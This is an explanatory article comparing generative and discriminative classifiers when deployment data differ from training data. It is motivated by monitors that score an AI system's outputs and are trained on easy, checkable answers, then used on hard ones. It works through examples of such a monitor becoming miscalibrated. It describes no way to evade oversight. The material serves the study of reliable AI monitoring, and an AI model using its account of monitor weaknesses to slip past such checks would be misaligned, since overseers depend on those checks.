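# Generative and discriminative classifiers when deployment data differ from training data

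## What the two kinds of classifier are, and how data can shift

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The two standard kinds are discriminative and generative. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the label. The two can disagree when the inputs that arrive after training differ from those in the training set.

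Such a difference is hard to avoid when supervising AI systems. Suppose a company wants a monitor, meaning a model that scores another AI system's outputs so that staff can review or block the suspect ones. To train it, staff collect answers from the AI system and mark each one correct or incorrect. They can do this confidently for school arithmetic, or for code with a good test suite. They then run the monitor on answers that none of them can check. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of advice on experimental design, where feedback arrives only after someone has run the experiment. Staff may also be unable to mark answers to questions that have an objective answer. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that physics PhD students and PhD holders can get up to 40% of sufficiently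 specialised physics problems wrong.

Nobody can measure the monitor's accuracy on the answers that matter most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, for hard-to-supervise tasks in general, developers have to predict how a model will generalise because they cannot evaluate its performance there directly. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study this problem using labelled easy examples, unlabelled hard examples and a pretrained language model. Easy-to-hard generalization means training on the labelled easy examples in the hope of good performance on the hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels and tries to draw out the language model's own judgement of what is true.

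### Four probabilities and Bayes' rule

Write x for the input and y for its label. For the monitor, x is an answer (or some numbers computed from it) and y is either "correct" or "incorrect". Four probabilities describe how the two go together:

- p(y), the prior, is the share of each label among all inputs.
- p(x|y), the class-conditional distribution, describes how the inputs of one class are spread out.
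- p(y|x), the posterior, is the probability of a label once the input is known.
- p(x) is how common an input is overall, whatever its label.

Bayes' rule connects them:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes. It is the same for every class, so a generative classifier can leave it out and pick the label with the largest p(x|y) p(y).

For example, suppose the monitor reduces every answer to a single score x. The scores follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect answers, and both distributions have standard deviation 1. Half of all answers are correct, so each class has a prior of 0.5. A score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation from the mean of the correct answers, where the bell curve has height 0.352, and one and a half standard deviations from the mean of the incorrect answers, where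 the height is 0.130. Multiplying each height by the prior gives 0.176 and 0.065, which add up to p(x) = 0.241. The posterior probability of "correct" is 0.176 / 0.241, or about 0.73.

If the prior changes so that only one answer in five is correct, but the score and both bell curves stay the same, the two products become 0.070 and 0.104. The probability of "correct" then falls to 0.40, and the label flips.

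### Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis

In this example the log-odds, meaning the logarithm of p(correct|x) / p(incorrect|x), are 2x plus the logarithm of the ratio of the priors. Slides from Ohio State on a 1975 comparison by the statistician Bradley Efron give the general form for two Gaussians with unit variance whose means are a distance Δ apart and centred on zero. The log-odds are then Δ times the position along the line joining the means, plus the same prior term, so they are a linear function of the input. There are two standard ways to estimate that function from data.

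Logistic regression is the discriminative one. For two classes its formula is

p(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵀx + θ)))

where β holds one weight per feature and θ is an offset. Training usually chooses β and θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible given the inputs, and no step of it estimates how the inputs themselves are distributed. With more than two classes, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, write it, each class gets its own weights and offset, and the class with the highest total wins.

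Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is the generative one. It models each class k as a Gaussian with its own mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σ, a table of how the features vary and co-vary, that all classes share. scikit-learn's *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a page from the manual of a widely used software library, derives from Bayes' rule a score for each class:

scoreₖ(x) = μₖᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + log p(y=k)

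The predicted label is the class with the highest score. With two classes, the weights on x are Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), the difference between the class means, scaled down along directions in which the data vary a lot within a class. In the monitor example, Σ is 1 and the means are +1 and −1, so the weight is 2. Logistic regression would arrive at the same weight given enough data of this kind. LDA computes the classifier directly from the class means, the pooled covariance and the class counts, without an iterative search.

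Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, call two such methods a generative-discriminative pair. Both use the same family of probability models, which the generative method fits to the inputs and labels jointly and the discriminative method fits only to the labels given the inputs. Their main example pairs logistic regression with naive Bayes, another generative classifier. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class, so p(x|y) is a product of one-feature distributions, and training on yes/no features consists of counting. For continuous features, Zheng and colleagues point out that each feature must have the same variance in every class, because otherwise the boundary between classes is no longer linear and the comparison with logistic regression is no longer fair.

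The two members of a pair differ in one term of the training objective. The joint log-probability log p(x, y) equals log p(y|x) + log p(x). Logistic regression maximises only log p(y|x) and, according to Penn State's *Connection between LDA and logistic regression*, makes no assumption about p(x). LDA maximises the whole sum, so its boundary depends on where the inputs lie as well as on their labels. This can be useful because LDA can use samples without labels, as the same page notes, and the company with the monitor has plenty of unlabelled hard answers. But it also means that a wrong assumption about the shape of the classes can move the boundary. Ng and Jordan quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's well-known argument for the discriminative approach, that one should solve the classification problem directly instead of solving a more general problem along the way.

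### Three meanings of "generative"

The literature uses the word "generative" for at least three kinds of model, and some of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between these meanings.

From here on, a generative classifier means a model of p(x|y) that picks the label by Bayes' rule. Ng and Jordan define it through the joint distribution p(x, y), which is equivalent because p(x, y) = p(x|y) p(y). The model doesn't have to be Gaussian. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) uses neural networks instead. For images, it uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and for text, it uses autoregressive language models, which predict each word-piece (token) from the ones before it.

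A density model is a model of p(x) alone, fitted to inputs without labels. It can measure how unusual an input is, but it can't predict the input's label. In the monitor example, an answer with a score of 6 lies far outside both bell curves, and p(x) there is about 300,000 times lower than at a score of 1, so a density model would flag the answer as unusual. The predicted label and its probability don't show that the answer is unusual. With equal priors, Bayes' rule still gives a probability of more than 99.999% that the answer is correct, because the "incorrect" curve is even lower at that point than the "correct" one.

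A generative verifier is a language model that reads a question and a proposed answer and writes its verdict as text, perhaps after written reasoning. Although it generates text, it is discriminative in the classical terminology because it models p(verdict|input). Li and colleagues likewise classify sampling an answer y from p(y|x) as a discriminative approach, and they include today's usual way of doing code completion and reasoning.

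The text models of Li and colleagues show that these distinctions depend little on architecture. Each is an ordinary autoregressive language model with one special token added per class. If the class token comes at the start of each text, the model is a generative classifier. The probabilities of the words that follow multiply to p(x|y), and one can classify a text by running the model once per class and comparing the results. If the class token comes at the end, the model is a density model combined with a discriminative classifier, because the word probabilities multiply to p(x) and the prediction of the final token is p(y|x).

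### How deployment data can differ from training data

A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution p(x, y) in training and in deployment. The joint distribution factors as p(x) p(y|x) or as p(y) p(x|y). In two of the standard types of shift, one factor changes and the other stays the same.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. If staff train the monitor mostly on algebra answers and users then send it mostly geometry, the mix of inputs has changed, but an answer that was correct before is still correct. Whether p(y|x) stays fixed depends on what x contains. Suppose x is only the length of the answer, and long answers are mostly right for school questions but mostly wrong for research questions. Moving from school to research questions then changes p(y|x) as well, so the shift is no longer covariate shift.

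In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. This happened in the worked example, where the share of correct answers fell from one in two to one in five, which lowered p(y|x) from 0.73 to 0.40. A malicious-code detector also faces label shift if its developers train it on equal numbers of safe and malicious scripts and then deploy it where nearly every script is safe.

Other names for shifts describe where the data come from. In subpopulation shift, the same groups occur in training and deployment but in different proportions. Li and colleagues give the example of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used to classify whether a person's hair is blond. The training data contain very few blond men, and a deployment population might contain many more. In domain shift, the deployment inputs come from a source that is absent from the training data. Camelyon17, a collection of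 microscope images of tissue, has training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. A dataset can also have both kinds of shift. In FMoW, a collection of satellite images, the regions of the world are the subpopulations and the passage of time creates the new domain. Under either kind of shift, p(y|x) may change or stay the same, so one has to check this separately for each dataset.

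### Spurious features, worst-group accuracy and effective robustness

A core feature predicts the label everywhere, while a spurious feature predicts it only in the training data. In CelebA, hair colour is the core feature and gender is a spurious one, because a model that predicts "not blond" for every man is right about nearly all the men in the training set. A rule that relies on a spurious feature is called a shortcut. In Camelyon17, a shortcut could rely on how a particular hospital stains its slides.

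Average accuracy hides shortcuts because the examples on which they fail are rare. Researchers therefore divide the test data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. In CelebA, the groups are blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 20 of them of blond men, and a classifier gets 30% of the blond men and 95% of the others right. Its average accuracy is 93.7%, but its worst-group accuracy is 30%. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to know, at least at test time, which feature is spurious.

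Studies of domain shift usually compare in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on test data drawn like the training data, with out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on the shifted data. A model with higher OOD accuracy than another may just be more accurate on both kinds of data. Effective robustness, a term that Li and colleagues credit to Taori and colleagues (2020), is meant to account for this. To calculate it, researchers plot the ID and OOD accuracy of many models, fit a trend, and measure how far a new model's OOD accuracy lies above it. If models with 90% ID accuracy typically have 70% OOD accuracy, a model with 90% ID and 76% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that improves on both measures but stays on the trend has no effective robustness, though it may still be useful in practice.

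### What "easy" can mean

Training sets for monitors tend to contain easy examples because those are the ones people can label. But "easy" has several meanings, and an example can be easy in one sense and not in another.

An item can count as easy if the people who label it independently give the same answer. Hase and colleagues list disagreement between people of similar expertise among the things that can make a question hard, along with people's uncertainty about their own solution, the time a solution takes, the need for specialised training, and the cost of any reliable way to find the answer. In their experiments, they measure each question's difficulty in several ways. American school science questions count as easy if they come from grades 3 to 5 and hard if they come from grade 8. Arithmetic word problems are easy if they take two or three reasoning steps and hard if they take six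 to eleven. They also use expert ratings, the type of thinking the question requires, and the length of the question or answer.

Other meanings of "easy" depend on a model rather than on people. An item can count as easy if some model puts nearly all of its probability on one label. This confidence can be computed without the correct label, and a model can be confident in a wrong one. The only model-based measure in Hase and colleagues' list does use the correct label. It is the average probability that models of one architecture give to that label after training on larger and larger amounts of data. Hase and colleagues use it to simulate a situation in which a weak supervisor cannot label the problems a stronger model has to solve.

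Geometrically, an easy example is one far from the decision boundary. For the monitor with the two bell curves and equal priors, the boundary is at a score of 0. If staff keep only answers for which one label has a probability above 0.9, they keep scores above 1.1 or below −1.1 and discard a little more than half of all answers. The training set then has no examples between −1.1 and 1.1. If the company uses the monitor for the answers its staff could not judge, all the deployment scores fall in that range. Selecting easy examples therefore creates a distribution shift even if the world has not changed between training and deployment. With more than one feature, the selection can also produce spurious features. For example, if the correct answers to easy questions are all short, length will look like a sign of correctness.

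In this example, the best possible rule answers "correct" for every score above 0, and it is right on about 96% of the easy answers and 73% of the hard ones. Even the best classifier therefore loses some accuracy on hard inputs, and only a loss beyond that counts against the method used to train a classifier. Selecting easy examples changes p(x), but it changes p(y|x) only if the selection depends on the label as well as the input.

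## What theory predicts, with and without covariate shift

Theorists first compared generative and discriminative classifiers on training and deployment data from the same distribution. In that setting, which kind does better depends on how many labelled examples each needs and on how well the generative classifier does when its model of the classes is wrong. Both factors also matter when the training set contains only easy examples.

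### LDA and logistic regression on Gaussian classes

Efron (1975) compared LDA with logistic regression on data that meet LDA's assumptions: two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix. With unlimited data, both methods find the best possible boundary. With m training examples, both make slightly more errors than the best possible rule, and this excess shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Efron divided LDA's excess by that of logistic regression and called the ratio the relative efficiency of logistic regression. An efficiency of one half means logistic regression needs twice as many examples to do equally well.

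The table gives some of Efron's values for two equally common classes, as reprinted in Lee and Wang's *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*. Distances are in standard deviations, and the last column is one divided by the efficiency.

| Distance between class means | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples needed, relative to LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1.01 |
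| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2.92 |

The monitor from the earlier example has scores centred on +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, so it belongs in the row for a distance of 2, where logistic regression needs about 11% more labels than LDA. Efron concludes that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as effective as LDA, which corresponds to distances of roughly 3 to 3.5.

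The gap widens with distance because logistic regression gives little weight to examples whose labels are nearly certain. It weights each example by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "correct" at that input. For the monitor, this weight is 0.25 at a score of 0 but only 0.018 at a score of 2. LDA weights all examples in a class equally when it computes the class average. This makes LDA efficient if the classes are Gaussian, but if they are not, distant examples can shift its estimate a lot.

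### Naive Bayes and the number of features

Ng and Jordan dropped the assumption that the generative model is true. They first proved that, with unlimited data, logistic regression's error is no higher than that of naive Bayes. Both methods produce linear boundaries. Ng and Jordan analyse logistic regression as if it minimised training errors directly, so it converges to the best linear boundary, while naive Bayes may converge to a worse one.

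For example, suppose the monitor has two independent scores, each distributed like the original one, but the data table contains five copies of the first. The best rule adds the two scores and has an error of 7.9%. Naive Bayes treats the copies as five independent pieces of evidence, so it gives the first score five times the weight of the second. Its error is 12.0%, and more data will not reduce it.

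Their other result concerns how fast each method approaches its own limit. Let n be the number of features. Logistic regression needs on the order of n examples. This follows from a standard bound based on VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, VC dimension grows in proportion to n. Naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n examples. The argument for this has two steps.

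With n yes/no features and two classes, naive Bayes estimates 2n frequencies, one for each feature in each class. The chance that any one frequency is badly off falls exponentially with the number of examples. The chance that at least one is badly off is at most the sum of these 2n chances, so the number of examples needed to guarantee that all are accurate grows only logarithmically with n. To put every frequency within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability, the usual bound gives about 450 examples per class for 100 features and about 680 for 10,000.

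The second step is to work out how errors in the parameters affect predictions. The log-odds are a sum of n terms, so small errors in each term could add up to an error proportional to n. But if a fixed fraction of the features carries information about the label, the sum typically grows in proportion to n too. The errors then rarely change its sign, and therefore the predicted label, provided that few inputs have log-odds close to zero. When the features really are independent within each class, the probability that an input's log-odds are close to zero shrinks exponentially as n grows.

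Together the two results predict that naive Bayes will do better with little data and that logistic regression will catch up and usually overtake it. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 small public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each, and found the predicted pattern in most of them. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets too small to show it doing so. They also explain why Efron found a much smaller advantage for the generative classifier. His LDA estimates a full covariance matrix, which cannot be inverted when there are fewer examples than features, whereas naive Bayes estimates only one variance per feature.

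Zheng and colleagues extended the theory to any fixed number of classes and found the same orders, log n for naive Bayes and n for logistic regression. The earlier theory assumed that logistic regression is trained by minimising the number of errors, which is computationally hard. They instead analysed the logistic loss, which people minimise in practice, and proved a bound that converts excess logistic loss into excess error. Their other assumptions resemble those of Ng and Jordan: no class is too rare, no feature is almost constant within a class, and a fixed fraction of features distinguishes any two classes. They then trained both classifiers on features that large pretrained vision models extracted from CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 images. Naive Bayes approached its limit faster in every setting. The crossover that Ng and Jordan described appeared for models whose pretraining had used labels.

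The log n result need not hold for every generative classifier. Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, point out that the proof relies on naive Bayes splitting into separate small estimation problems, one per feature. Generative models in general, including diffusion models and language models, do not split this way. Prasad, Niculescu-Mizil and Ravikumar (2017), in *On Separability of Loss Functions, and Revisiting Discriminative Vs Generative Models*, generalize this kind of separability and use it to derive convergence rates for both generative and discriminative models when there are many features.

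### What a wrong model costs

Liang and Jordan compared generative and discriminative training for exponential families, a broad class of models that includes Gaussians and many models of sequences. They measured performance by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the true label. They split the excess loss into approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data, and estimation error, which comes from the finite sample.

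If the model is correct, neither method has any approximation error, and the generative method has the lower estimation error for large samples. In a small example, x and y are independent fair coin flips and the model has two parameters. With m training examples, the average estimation error is 3/(4m) for generative training and 1/m for discriminative training. Generative training has the lower error because it also uses the information that the inputs carry about the parameters.

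If the model is wrong, discriminative training reaches a lower log-loss with large samples, and its estimation error shrinks faster. It minimises the same log-loss used in testing, so it converges to the parameters with the lowest loss in the family. Near that minimum, a parameter error of size e raises the loss only in proportion to e². Parameter errors shrink like 1/√m, so the estimation error shrinks like 1/m. Generative training converges to the parameters that best fit the joint distribution, where the log-loss usually has a nonzero slope. A parameter error of size e then changes the loss in proportion to e, so the estimation error shrinks only like 1/√m.

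They tested this on part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. On newspaper text, with 38,000 training sentences, the discriminative version tagged 95.6% of test words correctly and the generative version 93.5%. Real sentences do not follow the simple chain model they used. They then generated artificial sentences from the trained generative model, so that the model was correct for the data, and trained both versions again on 1,000 of these sentences. This time the generative version did better, tagging 89.8% of test words correctly compared with 87.9% for the discriminative version.

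Liang and Jordan caution that the theory exaggerates the effect of small mistakes in a model. With unlimited data, even a tiny mistake makes the generative model lose, but at moderate sample sizes they still expect a nearly correct generative model to win. So without covariate shift, theory predicts that generative classifiers do better when labels are scarce and the model of the classes is close to the truth. This advantage may not hold when the inputs change.

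### Maximum likelihood and importance weighting

Covariate shift changes p(x) between training and deployment but leaves p(y|x), which a discriminative classifier estimates, unchanged. A generative classifier instead estimates p(x|y), which equals p(y|x) p(x) / p(y) and so changes with p(x).

It doesn't follow that a discriminative classifier is safe. Training minimises the average loss over the training inputs, and users care about the average over the deployment inputs. Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed a remedy called importance weighting. It multiplies the loss on each training example by

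w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

If each training example is weighted by how common its input is in deployment relative to training, the weighted average loss on the training data is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in deployment. For example, an input that is three times as common in deployment as in training counts three times as much.

Importance weighting can help when the model cannot match the true relation everywhere. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the deployment inputs between 0 and 1. The unweighted line has slope 2, because it also has to follow the steeper part of the curve above 1. Importance weighting gives training points above 1 a weight of zero, which reduces the slope to 1 and the average squared error in deployment to one-sixteenth of its unweighted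 value.

If the model can express the true p(y|x), the weights are unnecessary. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof and credits the original analysis to Shimodaira. At any input x, the true p(y|x) has the lowest expected log-loss, and the loss of any other distribution for y exceeds it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Since the true parameters are best at every x, they are also best on average over any distribution of x, including those of the training and deployment inputs. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, state that maximum likelihood is known to lose its consistency under covariate shift, meaning that it no longer converges to the best answer. This applies only when the model cannot express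 the true p(y|x), as with the straight line fitted to a curve.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turned this into a result about finite samples. Shimodaira had shown that ordinary maximum likelihood is the best of all the weighted versions in the limit of large samples, when the model is correct. Ge and colleagues proved that no method of any kind can beat it by more than a constant factor in the worst case, once the sample is large enough. The excess log-loss in deployment is, up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

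trace(I_deploy · I_train⁻¹) / m

Here I_train is the Fisher information of the training inputs, a matrix that measures how precisely one labelled example determines each parameter. I_deploy is the same matrix for the deployment inputs, where it measures how much an error in each parameter worsens predictions. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is large if deployment depends heavily on a parameter that the training inputs give little information about. Without a shift, the two matrices are equal and the trace is the number of parameters.

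Importance weighting has a larger bound in this situation because it discards information by counting some examples less than others. It also requires the density ratio w(x) to stay below some limit. Suppose a pool of 1,000 answers contains about 325 easy ones, and staff can label all of those but can afford to label only 1% of the hard ones. That gives seven hard answers, each counting 100 times as much as an easy one, so those seven labels carry about two thirds of the total weight. If staff label no hard answers, p_train(x) is zero there and the weight is undefined. No reweighting of the easy examples can then reproduce the average over the hard ones, and the classifier has to extrapolate using the functional form its designers chose.

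Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are so flexible that they nearly contain the truth, which would make the well-specified case increasingly relevant. But their theorem also requires that the training data determine the parameters, and it covers only models with a fixed, finite set of parameters. A network flexible enough to contain the truth usually also contains many other functions that match it on the training inputs and differ elsewhere. Then I_train has no inverse and the bound is useless. For instance, if a spurious feature agrees with the core feature on every training example, the data cannot determine which of the two should get the weight. Researchers have studied that situation with simulations. Ge and colleagues leave models without these regularity conditions to future work. They also cite a 2023 proof by Ma and colleagues that plain maximum likelihood is not the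 best method under covariate shift for certain flexible models without a fixed number of parameters.

### A monitor trained on easy answers

The same monitor illustrates how these results apply to easy training data. When half of all answers are correct, the true log-odds that an answer with score x is correct are 2x. Suppose the training set contains only answers for which one label has a true probability of at least 0.95. The log-odds at 0.95 are 2.94, so these answers have scores of at least 1.47 or at most −1.47, and they make up about a third of all answers. Each keeps its true label, which for about 2% of them is the less likely one, as with an incorrect answer that has a score of 1.8.

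The selection depends on x alone, so p(y|x) is unchanged and this is covariate shift. Logistic regression has the correct form for p(y|x), so with enough data it recovers a slope of 2 and an offset of 0, even though the training data contain no answers with scores between −1.47 and 1.47. At a score of 0.5, it gives the correct probability of 0.73.

LDA fares differently. Cutting out the middle changes the shape of each class, and the remaining scores of the correct answers are no longer Gaussian. Their mean is 2.04 instead of 1, since the answers that remain are mostly those with high scores, and their variance is 0.58 instead of 1. The incorrect answers mirror this around zero. LDA's slope is the difference between the means divided by the variance:

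(2.04 + 2.04) / 0.58 ≈ 7.0

At a score of 0.5, LDA therefore gives a probability of about 0.97, where the truth is 0.73.

LDA's boundary is still at zero in this case because the two classes are mirror images. The two methods therefore agree on the label of every answer, but LDA's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the company accepts an answer without review whenever the monitor gives it at least a 95% chance of being correct. LDA's probability reaches 95% at a score of 0.42, but the true probability doesn't reach it until 1.47. With LDA, the company would accept every answer between these scores without review, and about 15% of them are incorrect.

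Without the symmetry, LDA's boundary also moves. If only one answer in five is correct, the true boundary is at a score of 0.69, but LDA fitted to answers selected at the same 95% level puts it at 0.51. Logistic regression again recovers the true boundary given enough data. LDA's boundary error lowers accuracy over all answers by only about 0.3 percentage points in this example.

Logistic regression can in principle learn from easy labels alone if it has enough of them, and the formula of Ge and colleagues estimates how many more it needs. In the symmetric example, logistic regression has two parameters, a slope and an offset. An easy label is about as informative about the slope as a randomly chosen one, because its large distance from zero makes up for its small weight p(1 − p). It is between five and six times less informative about the offset, which locates the boundary. The trace in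 the formula is 2 when training and deployment inputs are alike. It rises to about 6.6 if the company trains on easy answers and deploys on all answers, and to about 8.8 if it deploys only on the hard ones. Logistic regression therefore needs three to four times as many easy labels as it would need randomly chosen ones.

Not all generative classifiers would fail in this way. A generative model that fitted Gaussians with the middle removed would recover the correct slope. A very flexible one could learn the cut-off shapes from the data and give the right probabilities for easy answers. Between −1.47 and 1.47, however, it would find almost no answers in either class, so its prediction would be a ratio of two tiny numbers that depend on how the model fills gaps. The theory gives no general prediction for that ratio, so the behaviour of diffusion models and language models on hard inputs is largely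 an empirical question.

### When the selection also depends on the label

Now suppose that staff drop the 2% of training answers whose label differs from the likely one. They might think these are labelling errors, or they might keep only answers on which the score and the reviewer agree. Every remaining answer scoring above 1.47 is then correct, and every one scoring below −1.47 is incorrect.

After this small change, maximum likelihood has no finite solution for logistic regression. The data are now separable, meaning that some boundary classifies every training example correctly, so a steeper slope always makes the observed labels more probable. For example, raising the slope from 2 to 4 raises the probability assigned to a correct answer with a score of 1.5 from 0.953 to 0.998. In practice, the slope at which training stops depends on the penalty for large weights or the number of training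 steps, and the resulting probabilities are of little use for the hard answers. LDA still gives a finite slope, but it is now about 15.5, and the probability it reports at a score of 0.5 is above 0.999.

The labels that staff dropped were the only evidence that a high-scoring answer can be wrong. Dropping them changed p(y|x) from 0.95 or more to exactly 1, so this is no longer covariate shift and the guarantee for maximum likelihood doesn't apply. Real training sets for monitors may well resemble this version more than the previous one, because reviewers tend to disagree about or mislabel answers that look right but are wrong, and a rule that keeps only clear cases will remove those answers.

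### What unlabelled answers can add

So far both classifiers have used only the labelled easy answers. A generative model can also use the company's whole pool of unlabelled answers, easy and hard, by fitting a mixture of two Gaussians to their scores.

In the symmetric example, suppose the classes have means +μ and −μ and a common variance σ². The variance of the whole pool is then σ² + μ². The average of x⁴ minus three times the squared pool variance is −2μ⁴, rather than the zero expected for a single Gaussian. In the monitor's pool, the variance is 2 and the average of x⁴ is 10, so the difference is 10 − 12 = −2. This gives μ = 1 and σ² = 1, and hence the correct slope of 2, without any labels. With 1,000 unlabelled answers, the slope calculated this way has a standard error of about 0.28. At a score of 0.5, slopes within one standard error of 2 give probabilities between 0.70 and 0.76,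 much closer to the truth than LDA's 0.97.

The mixture alone is not enough to tell which of the two groups contains the correct answers, but a few labels can settle this, and easy labels work best. A single randomly chosen label lies on the wrong side of zero about 16% of the time, which would swap the two groups, compared with about 2% for a single easy label. A majority vote of three easy labels fails about once in 800 cases, and a vote of five about once in 12,000.

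Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover proved the general form of this argument in *On the Exponential Value of Labeled Samples* (1995). If unlimited unlabelled data reveal the distribution of each class, and labels are needed only to identify which class is which, the error approaches the lowest possible error exponentially fast in the number of labels. LDA and logistic regression approach it at a rate of 1/m in Efron's setting, where they learn from labelled data alone.

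Even in this favorable case, the argument depends on the shape of the classes. With means two standard deviations apart, the pooled scores form a single flat-topped hump, and the method can separate the two groups only because it assumes that each one is Gaussian. The method also needs the whole pool. If the company fits the mixture only to the answers its staff could not judge, those between −1.47 and 1.47, the same calculation gives a slope of about 8.7, which is even worse than training LDA on the easy answers. Both fits go wrong because truncating a Gaussian leaves a distribution that is not Gaussian.

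Castelli and Cover's result also relies on a stronger assumption, that the clusters in the data correspond to the labels. A pool of answers could also divide into algebra and geometry, or into long and short answers, and fitting a two-part mixture will find whichever division best explains the inputs. A few labels may reveal a wrong division, because each cluster will contain both correct and incorrect answers. But if the labels come from easy questions, and the correct answers to those happen to be the short ones, the labels will match the division by length and appear to confirm it. Researchers who looked for clusters of true and false statements inside language models have run into this problem.

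### When p(x) informs p(y|x)

The mixture's success is compatible with the proof by Ge and colleagues that nothing substantially beats maximum likelihood on the labelled training data alone, because the two settings make different assumptions about p(x). Their lower bound fixes the input distributions while the parameters of p(y|x) vary, so unlabelled inputs carry no information about those parameters. In the Gaussian mixture, the same μ and σ² determine both p(x) and p(y|x), so learning p(x) also means learning p(y|x).

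*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012) proposes that the reasonable assumption for a given task depends on whether x causes y or y causes x. It assumes that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns it into its effect are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. If x causes y, p(x) describes the cause and p(y|x) the mechanism, so unlabelled inputs should not help to estimate p(y|x). If y causes x, the independent parts are p(y) and p(x|y). Both p(x) and p(y|x) are then built from these parts, so p(x) can carry information about p(y|x). *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes a formal version in which, if a measure of dependence between p(x) and p(y|x) is assumed to be zero when x causes y, it is strictly positive when y causes x.

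Predicting house prices from neighbourhood features is an example of x causing y, and predicting breast cancer from laboratory measurements is an example of y causing x. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* also points out that some older theorems about learning from unlabelled data implicitly assume that y causes x. They require the features to be independent of one another given the label, as one would expect if the label is their only common cause. Naive Bayes makes the same assumption.

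Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing ordinary regression with a semi-supervised version that also uses unlabelled inputs. On all seven datasets where they judged the target to be a cause of some of the inputs, the unlabelled data reduced the error (p = 0.016). On nine datasets where they judged the inputs to be the causes, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). The first p-value is the smallest this two-sided test can produce with seven datasets, but seven is a small sample, and the researchers relied on their own judgement to sort the datasets. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) found the same pattern in language tasks, through an experiment on deciphering encoded text and a review of published studies.

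Many tasks have both causes and effects of the label as inputs. For example, a doctor may predict a disease from risk factors, which help cause it, and symptoms, which it causes. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) shows that the useful information in unlabelled data is then in how the effects are distributed given the causes. In the medical example, this means looking for clusters of symptoms among people with similar risk factors rather than in the whole population.

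For a monitor, the causal direction depends on what it reads. An answer's content determines whether it is correct, so a monitor that reads only the text is predicting an effect from its cause, and by this argument a model of p(x) should add little. Unlabelled answers would still show which inputs are common in deployment, which helps if the model of p(y|x) is wrong and needs importance weights. A score may also reflect something that influences correctness, such as whether the AI system knew the subject. Schölkopf and colleagues expect unlabelled data to help in this case too, where the score and the label have a common cause. However, the clusters would separate knowledge from guesswork, so lucky guesses and confident errors would be misclassified.

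## Controlled experiments on synthetic data

The theory doesn't predict how much a classifier will rely on a spurious feature that agrees with the label on most training examples. Artificial data allow a direct test, because the researcher decides which feature is core and how often the spurious one agrees with the label. Two teams ran such tests on nearly the same Gaussian data and reached opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues found that a generative classifier ignored a spurious feature that a discriminative one relied on. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper from Amazon, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found that generative classifiers relied on the spurious feature more than discriminative ones did.

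### The data

Both teams adapted a design that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). The label is −1 or +1, each half the time, and every input contains three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the label.
- The spurious feature has the same sign as the label in 90% of examples (the majority group) and the opposite sign in the other 10% (the minority group).
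- The noise features are random numbers that carry no information about the label.

In Li and colleagues' version, the spurious feature takes only two values, +B and −B, while in Kasa and colleagues' version it varies around two such values. Kasa and colleagues also test their classifiers on data with the spurious feature removed.

### LDA against logistic regression

Li and colleagues compared LDA with logistic regression on inputs with 1,026 features, of which 1,024 were noise. The core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15 around −1 or +1, so the classes were 13 standard deviations apart and this feature alone could separate them perfectly.

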